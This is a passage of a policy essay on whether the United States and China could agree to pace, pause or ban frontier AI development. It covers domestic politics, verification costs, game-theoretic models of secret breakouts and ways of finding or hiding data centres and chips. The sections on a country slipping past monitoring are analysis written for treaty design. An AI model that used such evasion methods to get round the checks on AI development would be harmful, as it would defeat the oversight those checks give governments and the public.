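Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that households spend 2.7 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. This effect would explain about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. By the same estimate, a $10 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $270 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of GDP. The article argues that losing the recent gains probably would not shrink the economy by itself, but that a disorderly fall could do more harm by making everyone uncertain.

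AI developers are more exposed to limits than the country as a whole. In 2025 OpenAI took in about $13 billion and had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over roughly eight years. Sales across the industry have grown very fast since then, but commitments of that size depend on the growth continuing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies are less willing to slow down the more they discount future profits, and a company that must find the money for next year's chips has to put next year ahead of later profits.

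So far, investors have tolerated small delays. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been relieved that the delays were so short.

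### What China has at stake

China spends much less on AI than the United States. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese investment in AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion), with more than half coming from the government. Alibaba, one of the largest private investors, had pledged 380 billion yuan over three years. A slowdown would therefore leave fewer half-built data centres in China than in the United States, and would worry shareholders less.

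Beijing's main economic plan for AI is to spread it through the rest of the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a document on its "AI Plus" programme, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The targets are for use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China's workforce is shrinking and its property market has been weak for years, so the Communist Party needs another source of growth.

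Openly released models are central to the plan. A factory or a city government can download one, adapt it and run it on its own machines without paying for each use. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and earns money when customers rent its computers to run them. Open release also lets Chinese developers reach foreign users they don't have the chips to serve. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models had about 17 percent of downloads on the Hugging Face site in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. The Center for American Progress calls open models a centrepiece of China's global AI strategy.

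A rule against publishing powerful models would hurt China in a way that pacing would not. Chinese factories would have to rent access from a few approved suppliers, and foreign users would lose one of their main reasons to choose a Chinese model.

### Whether China would lose less from a frontier limit

Some analysts argue that China wants widespread adoption of AI more than superintelligence, so it would lose less from a limit on frontier models. The best evidence for this view is AI Plus, China's plan to spread AI through its economy. Xi Jinping also told the Politburo in April 2025 that the country's AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. American private investors put about twelve times as much into AI as Chinese ones did in 2024, so China has staked less on frontier models.

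But leading Chinese companies describe larger ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said his company is aiming for AGI, and Chinese laboratories are working on AI that improves itself. The government supports some of this work. The AI Plus document also calls for stronger underlying models, and at the April meeting Xi asked for breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software.

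Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in 2023 that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them. If that is still true, AI Plus may miss its targets. But a pause would then cost China even less in the short run, because existing models would have more capability that its firms had yet to use.

The claim seems right about the government's spending but doubtful about the best laboratories, and it holds only for certain limits. China would probably lose less output than the United States from a few years of pacing or a pause, but more from restrictions on open models. Beijing might still reject a limit that would cost China less than the United States if it also locked in an American lead.

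### Terms that survive at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. Leaders negotiate with each other, and each also needs approval at home from a legislature, a party, an army or an industry. Putnam called the deals that would win this approval a country's "win-set". An agreement has to lie inside both countries' win-sets.

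In the 100-point example, the two governments' leaders would accept any deal that gives the country now ahead between 50 and 70 points. Suppose that country's legislature rejects any deal that gives it less than 60, and the other country's ruling party rejects any deal that gives it more than 65. The range of possible deals shrinks to between 60 and 65. If the legislature insists on at least 68, no deal can pass, even though both governments' leaders would have preferred many deals to a race.

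A small win-set can also help a negotiator. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything below 60 may get 60 from a rival who would otherwise have offered 52. But if both sides exaggerate their constraints at home, they may miss a deal that would have passed.

Costs at home also tend to outweigh benefits because they arrive earlier and are easier to see. A fall in share prices is reported the same day, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that a pause prevented. Donald Trump responded to the third-quarter growth figures by saying "the country is doing unbelievably well", and he would have to explain any slowdown that followed a deal with China.

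#### Who could block a deal

A formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can stop one. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. A president can avoid the two-thirds requirement by making an executive agreement, but a later president could drop it. A pause would probably also still need a law to bind private companies.

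The new Congress may be friendlier to limits than the president is. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects an appetite for strict AI laws but notes that they would have to survive a presidential veto. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the outgoing Republican speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in September and warned about China. Chipmakers and cloud companies would lose sales if demand for computing grew more slowly.

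Xi has fewer formal obstacles. China's legislature has to ratify important treaties, but it doesn't reject the party leadership's decisions. Opposition would come earlier, from the armed forces, ministries responsible for growth and local governments that have invested in AI. Local officials could also undermine a deal after Xi signed it by letting a favoured company continue in secret. Putnam called this "involuntary defection" because the leader breaks a promise without choosing to. Xi's power also makes it harder for him to claim that opponents at home prevent him from conceding more.

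| Limit | Who would bear the cost in the United States | Who would bear the cost in China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Companies with embarrassing incidents | Companies with embarrassing incidents |
| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Leading laboratories; firms that use free Chinese models | Developers of open models; firms and cities that use them |
| Human control of weapons | Makers of autonomous weapons | Makers of autonomous weapons |
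| Testing before release | Leading laboratories; startups too, if the rules cover small models | Developers that publish new models often |
| Pacing | Frontier laboratories, chipmakers and shareholders | Frontier laboratories |
| Verified pause | The same groups, more heavily | Frontier laboratories, and later AI Plus |
| Ban on superintelligence | Everyone who would have shared in the later gains | Everyone who would have shared in the later gains |

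Domestic groups can also make a deal easier. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Putnam found that officials in each country already wanted their own country's measure but couldn't get it adopted without foreign pressure. The leading American AI companies could now make a deal on AI limits easier in the same way.

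### The American companies that want limits

Although companies usually fight limits on their own products, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a letter in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison (2026), 1,324 people had signed by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

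In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, but not halt training or progress, so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei also wrote that if democracies slowed down alone by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead has averaged about seven months since 2023. By his own reasoning, the United States can't get the time he wants unless China slows down too. His argument for pacing therefore also supports a deal with Beijing, which could allow a longer slowdown without shrinking the American lead.

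On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside each laboratory, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he also suggested letting the government block training runs or releases.

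None of this supports a pause, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman came closer to supporting a ceiling by proposing shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Industry support therefore makes pacing and testing easier to approve in Washington, but it helps much less with a verified pause or a permanent ban.

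Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. If Beijing asked for chips in return for slowing down, it would lose Amodei's support, and he has argued harder for slowing down than any other American executive. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who Parekh says in a companion post has opposed Amodei on China all year, would presumably welcome looser controls.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

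David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators but startups can't. In October he objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold he expected most of Silicon Valley to cross eventually. But he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

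His argument is strong against audits with a low threshold but weak against the speed limit, which would mainly bind companies that already have a frontier model. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the federal rules, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company seeking protection would want neither. A slowdown could still suit Anthropic by preserving its position near the front. Self-interest and real fear can both lead a company to support a slowdown, so neither side can settle the argument by guessing at motives.

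Sacks also dared the companies to slow down without waiting for a law. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly meets that challenge, but it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days in the company's own proposal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Such a small step fits the companies' claim that none of them can slow down much alone, but it would also fit a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little.

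The companies may have less influence in Washington than their size suggests. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. The industry's support for pacing still matters, because the industry would normally be its best-funded opponent.

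### Whether Chinese companies want limits

No leading Chinese developer is known to have asked for frontier AI development to slow down. Berkowitz, a journalist, wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". His judgement was brief, but the public record supports it.

Chinese companies have made milder safety promises. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, joined American companies in signing a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, pledged to an industry alliance that they would test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. These promises cover how a company builds and releases its models but don't restrict how fast it advances. A Huawei chairman came closer to the opposite position by suggesting that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can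 feel the risks.

Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than the companies. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu president, signed an international statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both now work at Tsinghua University, so their signatures don't commit any company.

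The companies' silence is hard to interpret. They may share the Chinese government's suspicion of calls for a slowdown. They also have little to gain from campaigning for a policy the party hasn't adopted, whatever their engineers think in private. If Xi accepted pacing, they would probably comply, or at least say they did. But he would be acting without the pressure from inside the industry that an American president already faces, and American officials couldn't point to a Chinese executive like Amodei when sceptics said China would never slow down.

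## Whether an agreement would survive cheating and the cost of checking

If Xi accepted pacing, American officials would have to judge whether Chinese laboratories had really slowed down, and Chinese officials would have to judge the same about American ones. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, costs money and can reveal secrets. Both governments might welcome a limit if compliance were guaranteed, but still decide that no limit they could verify was worth the expense and the risk to their secrets.

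In the 100-point example, if checking is free, both sides accept any deal that gives the leader between 50 and 70 points. If checking takes 6 points from each side, the leader needs a share of at least 56 to end up with 50, and the follower can concede no more than 64. At 10 points each, only a share of 60 works, and above that no deal is acceptable to both sides. Together they can lose at most 20 points to checking, because a race would waste 20.

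Some limits need little checking. Neither country would gain much by secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, and anyone can see when a company publishes a powerful model. The cost of checking matters most for pacing, a verified pause and a ban on superintelligence, because a country that secretly broke one of these could win the race.

### How much monitoring a pause would need

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates this cost for a pause in which two countries stop building more capable models but continue their safety research. Either country can attempt a breakout, a secret advance that breaches the agreement. The other can still respond until the breakout becomes decisive, a period called the response window. If it discovers the breakout within that window, it goes back to racing.

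Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the most powerful AI at 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
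| It breaks out and the rival does not respond (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs make the pause a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose monitoring would uncover a breakout at a rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance of catching a breakout in time is then 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival catches it and 3.2 if not, while complying is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. That requires

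*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)) ≈ 0.383.

The number ξ measures the temptation to break out. With a 12-month window, the countries need a detection rate of at least 0.032 per month. At that minimum rate, monitoring would take about 31 months on average to uncover a breakout.

Each country will pay for monitoring only as long as it still does better than in a race. Pausing gains it C − R = 1.5, and each unit of monitoring costs η = 27, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. A deal is possible because the minimum monitoring it requires, 0.032 findings a month, is below that limit. But even this minimum costs each country about 0.86, more than half of what it gains by pausing.

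A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad bet on average, but it may seem low for an agreement about national survival, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. A security agency that wanted to hold cheating's success rate to 10 percent would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Senators asked to approve a treaty with China might well insist on that stricter standard.

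### Why monitoring costs more as a pause goes on

While both sides comply, their models stay the same, but they keep adding chips. The later a follower broke the agreement, the more compute it would have and the sooner it would reach the leader's level. If compute doubles every six months, the time the leader has to respond shrinks by more than half in two years.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed each month | Cost to each country | Gain left after that cost |
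|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain ends at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. If a country needs a month to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, the gain ends at month 14.8. If it needs two months, the gain ends at month 10.9.

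If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would stay worthwhile through month 31.8. By then only about four months of the planned 36 would remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could overtake it, and the calculation would no longer apply. At double the cost, the pause would not be worthwhile even on the first day.

In this model, a freeze on new chips would stop the window from shrinking. But it would preserve the American advantage in compute, which would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

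#### Closer rivals and matched safety research

The follower in the main example gets 81 percent of its early progress by learning from the leader. This learning slows as the gap closes, but progress from the follower's own research doesn't, so a follower that relies more on its own research leaves the leader less time to respond.

| Case | Last month in which the pause is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
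| Learning from the leader supplies only 41 percent of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The two are equal, and a lead of 6 months would be decisive | Never |
| The two are equal, and a lead of 12 months would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The two are equal, and a lead of 18 months would be decisive | 22.8 |
| The leader's share of control is 55 percent instead of 50 | 10.8 |
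| Both countries do the same safety research, and each checks the other's | 25.5 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A pause between such rivals becomes possible if monitoring costs half as much.

In the simplest bargaining model, a change in relative strength that both sides recognise shifts the range of agreements both would accept without narrowing it. Once the two sides have to pay for monitoring, a closer race can narrow that range or eliminate it. China's progress in the summer of 2026 may therefore have made a pause harder to enforce, whatever its effect on Washington's willingness to negotiate. American efforts against distillation could make one easier to enforce. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the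 follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, provided that it doesn't make up the difference through its own research.

The case with a 55 percent share shows that terms favouring the leader make the follower more tempted to break out, because it gains less by complying.

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In a simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoffs raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will accept a higher cost of monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises that cost by more than about 27 percent.

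#### How far to trust the dates

These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from evidence. The model also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so it can't represent a government that would rather race than have both sides pause. Even when monitoring is affordable, each country may race because it expects the other to.

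The model also assumes that every finding is true and that both governments accept it. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking failed partly because China answered each American accusation only with a denial. If a finding were disputed, the accuser would have to either ignore a possible breakout or end an agreement that its rival might be honoring.

Monitoring deters cheating only because the country that discovers a breakout will resume racing. In the main example, that country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so the threat is believable. But if a race between the two countries would probably end in catastrophe, it does better by waiting. Its rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout.

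*Agreements Have a Clock* tests this with a scenario in which an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The threat to resume racing becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the pause is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause gains so little that its benefits outweigh the burden of monitoring only through month 0.1. Fear of losing control of AI gives the two governments a reason to make a deal, but it can also weaken enforcement unless they have a penalty for cheating that is less dangerous than a race.

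### What inspectors would learn

The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers money and effort. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat spending on inspections as negligible compared with spending on weapons, and the only monitoring cost they count is what the inspections reveal.

In one model of arms control, one state can secretly invest in weapons and another tries to detect it. The arming state chooses whether to admit inspectors. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or by winning an arms race.

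Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting the weapons and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a violation at once. It would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both sides would have saved the cost of the arms race until then. A short response window therefore rules out a deal only if thorough checking is too expensive or reveals too much beyond compliance.

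In the 100-point example, revealing too much can leave no split that both sides would accept. Suppose the leader's inspectors learn enough about the follower's data centres to raise the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85, perhaps by sabotaging the centres or copying the follower's methods. The leader can then expect 75 points if it abandons the deal, so it stays only if the deal gives it at least 75. The follower can expect 30 if it turns the inspectors away and races, so it will give the leader at most 70. If inspections raised the leader's chance only to 0.7, the leader would demand at least 60, and both sides could accept any split that gave it between 60 and 70.

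#### Inspections that governments refused

Iraq suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. The obstruction helped convince American officials that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would expose gaps in its own forces. Naval limits worked better because spies could track battleships without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could watch from outside. They accepted inspections in the few cases where both thought inspectors would learn little else of value, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range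 missiles.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, since legislators and generals often oppose arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents are persuasive because states refuse inspections strict enough to satisfy them. In Vaynman's later work, domestic politics can also help, because uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

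#### How exposed AI laboratories would be

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most threatening when the restricted activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, or takes place next to other secrets. A large training run needs a huge building full of expensive chips, which makes it easier to inspect than a biological weapons laboratory. But the same chips also run services for ordinary customers, and a frontier laboratory's computers hold trade secrets worth billions of dollars. The American armed forces also want the newest commercial models, so an inspector at an American laboratory would be visiting a military supplier.

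Counting chips in a commercial data centre would probably reveal little beyond the building's layout. Examining the programs running on them could reveal the methods that give a country its lead, and inspections of military data centres would be more sensitive still. China would probably find the same inspection more threatening than the United States would, because it publishes less about its government and armed forces, so inspectors would have more to discover. Threats of sabotage make inspections riskier for both countries, since an inspector who sees how a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable the building.

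### What inspectors could check in 2026

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors checking a limit on compute have to watch the chips that each country declares, follow new chips from the factory, and find chips that a country has hidden.

Methods for checking compliance differ greatly in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. Scher and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They thought inspectors could start visiting data centres at once, but that most technical methods needed years of research.

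| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | How many chips are there and whether they stay | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how much compute | Usable now, if the companies cooperate |
| Satellite images | The location of large data centres | Usable now |
| Electricity readings | Heavy, steady use of power, but not its purpose | Usable now for rough detection |
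| Software that classifies computing work | Whether chips are training a model | Up to 95 percent accurate with cooperative users; untested against deliberate evasion |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Which training run took place, without revealing its secrets | Needs research |

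New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the fast memory they need. China's own chipmakers would also have to admit inspectors, and Beijing might resist because it sees those companies as its protection against American export controls.

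#### Finding hidden data centres

Finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. In the study they rely on, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A hundred such chips fit in a shipping container. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government actively hid it. They add that their estimate rests on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

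Ownership records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would still have less than 1 percent as many chips as the leading American laboratory, whose estimated 1.8 million chips are also newer and faster. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, the hidden site would advance at less than 8 percent of that laboratory's speed, and one with 100,000 H100s at less than a quarter. Hidden sites therefore seem a poor way to break a one-year pause, but a serious threat to a ban meant to last for decades.

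#### Checks that reveal less

Some methods of checking could reassure a rival without revealing much to it. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything outside. The group could still answer users' questions with an existing model, but it could not join efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check this, but they would not need to see the code.

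Hardware guarantees would go further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden uses. Both governments would have to trust the processor. Chinese engineers would have reason to look for hidden weaknesses in an American design, since many people suspect the US National Security Agency planted some in encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest the two sides could design the processor together, or fit each chip with two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip will work.

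Factories would also need supervision. If inspectors tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch containing 1,000 doctored ones. That would deter large-scale cheating, but a single doctored device could be enough to steal a powerful model. Ansari argues that governments shouldn't wait for hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that reveal tampering, and AI chips could meet the same standard.

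These methods could ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but for now a government that wants strong assurance must mostly rely on cruder methods. For example, inspectors could confirm that a country has switched its chips off, but switching them off would also stop people from using existing models.

The United States could test some checks before any agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections of data centres that buy American chips, and short-notice requests for buyers to send back randomly chosen chips. Such tests would show how well the methods work, but Chinese scholars who insist on reciprocity would be unlikely to accept one-sided checks as a model for a treaty.

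Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers whether inspectors could review the data that developers use for training. Existing proposals for proving which data went into a model need more work before anyone could use them, and negotiators might struggle to define which improvements in data to forbid.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

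A government can test a rival's public models, but it usually can't see the models that the rival's laboratories use internally. This matters most for pacing, because both sides keep training and each has to judge how fast the other is going. A pause doesn't require that judgment, since any training of a more capable model is a violation.

Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in a version of their model in which two companies agree to advance only as fast as safety research. Each company sees the other's progress only when the other releases a model, after a fixed delay, so a company that cheats can run at full speed for the whole delay. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the delay is a year, the cheater gains the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress before its rival notices.

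When the danger from racing is low enough, both companies race no matter how quickly they release their models. When it is high enough, pacing can last no matter how long the delay is. Between those levels, pacing lasts only if the delay is short.

How short depends on how close the companies are to preferring a race. Suppose each company's full-speed progress raises its own profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 6 percent, and both discount the future at 8 percent a year. With safety research at half speed, both prefer racing if the chance of disaster is below 2 percent a year.

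| Yearly chance of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2.1 percent | About 7 months |
| 2.2 percent | About 14 months |
| 3 percent | More than 6 years |

If all these yearly rates were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long. In either case, secrecy does the most damage when both sides think pacing is only slightly better than racing. A government that doubts AI is very dangerous but might accept pacing on good terms would be in that position.

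Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal models. The law Amodei proposed in November would put such evaluators inside every American frontier laboratory. The Chinese government would still need a reason to believe an American evaluator, and the US government would want comparable access to Chinese laboratories. Unreleased models are also among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so the checks that would help most with pacing are among those that would expose the most sensitive information.

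### How agreements become harder to check

Verification tools should improve with research, but the amount they have to check is growing. *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. It rates the wide spread of AI chips as difficult to reverse, along with methods of training one model across many small sites. Those methods would let a country combine clusters that are each too small to attract attention.

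It rates progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method. Such progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by an estimated threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the number in the smallest data centre that satellites reliably find. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 30.

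A pause of more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. *The Closing Window* suggests that inspectors could interview researchers regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. This method would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

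If a dangerous model already existed, a government couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the files for the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The other side would therefore have to monitor small clusters that could run the model, as well as the large ones that could train a new one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If a developer had already published the model, inspections could do little to contain it.

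An early limit is therefore cheaper to check than a late one, but governments may not know when their chance to set one early is ending. *The Closing Window* finds no reliable warning sign, and recommends that governments start tracking chips and funding better monitoring tools now. MIRI, the institute behind the paper, campaigns against superintelligence and so has its own reasons to urge haste. But the advice makes sense even for governments that don't share MIRI's fears, because these steps cost far less than a pause and don't commit any government to one.

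The timetable for hardware lends the advice some support. If chipmakers began work on built-in meters at the end of 2026, Ansari's figures imply that the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By mid-2032, even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only about 240, few enough to fit in three shipping containers.

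## Whether trades and treaty design could make a deal worthwhile to both

A government that would reject a limit on frontier AI by itself may accept it as part of a larger bargain. Suppose a limit would leave one country 8 points better off and the other 5 points worse off, so the second country would refuse it. If the first country also offers a concession, such as lower tariffs, that shifts 6 points from itself to the second, the first gains 2 points overall and the second gains 1. Any such concession between 5 and 8 points would leave both better off than no deal.

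The example assumes that the giver of a concession loses exactly as much as the receiver gains. The United States may lose less than China gains when it cuts a tariff, because American buyers pay part of that tariff. With other concessions, the giver loses more than the receiver gains. The first country can give up at most 8 points and the second needs at least 5, so the trade fails if the first loses more than 1.6 points for each point the second gains. Rivalry also narrows the range of workable concessions. If each side subtracts half of the other's gains from its own, the concession must be worth between 6 and 7 points, rather than between 5 and 8.

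Linking a limit to another deal helps much less when the limit harms one side more than it benefits the other. Suppose the first country gains 4 points from the limit and the second loses 5. Adding a tariff deal worth 3 points to each would give the package a total gain of 5 points, which the two could divide so that both came out ahead. But they would gain 6 points from the tariff deal alone, so they would include the limit only if the first country could credibly threaten to refuse the tariff deal without it.

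An AI limit linked to other issues also depends on the rest of the bargain. BigGo Finance reports that the current US-China trade truce expires in January 2027. If an AI pause were part of that truce, a quarrel over farm goods could end the pause.

### Whether a lead in AI can be shared

All these trades assume that the two sides can divide what they are competing for. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other permanently, it could not hand over part of that position. The two could still build the system together or draw lots for it, so the main obstacle, as Powell argued, is whether the winner would honour the arrangement. A country that lost the draw could not force the one controlling the most powerful AI to keep its promises.

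The benefits of AI are easier to share than the lead in developing it. An article on the site Lawfare points out that one person's use of a model doesn't prevent anyone else's, so the United States could share a new model with China almost for free. Copying a model does cost almost nothing, but running it still takes chips. A country that gives away its best model also loses its lead. A government therefore loses little by sharing if it wants AI's products, but a lot if it wants to stay ahead.

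The United States could share older models, medical discoveries or revenue and still keep its lead, but China would have to trust it to keep sharing. According to Brookings, the export controls on Anthropic's Fable model came only three days after its release. A Chinese planner would place little value on access that Washington can withdraw so quickly. Chips already delivered would be more reliable, but they would also be more dangerous for the United States to give.

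### What each side could offer

Which country needs compensation depends on the limit. The United States would have to compensate China for accepting a freeze that preserved the American lead, but if the limit were an equal ceiling for both countries, China would have to compensate the United States.

| Concession | Who would make it | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
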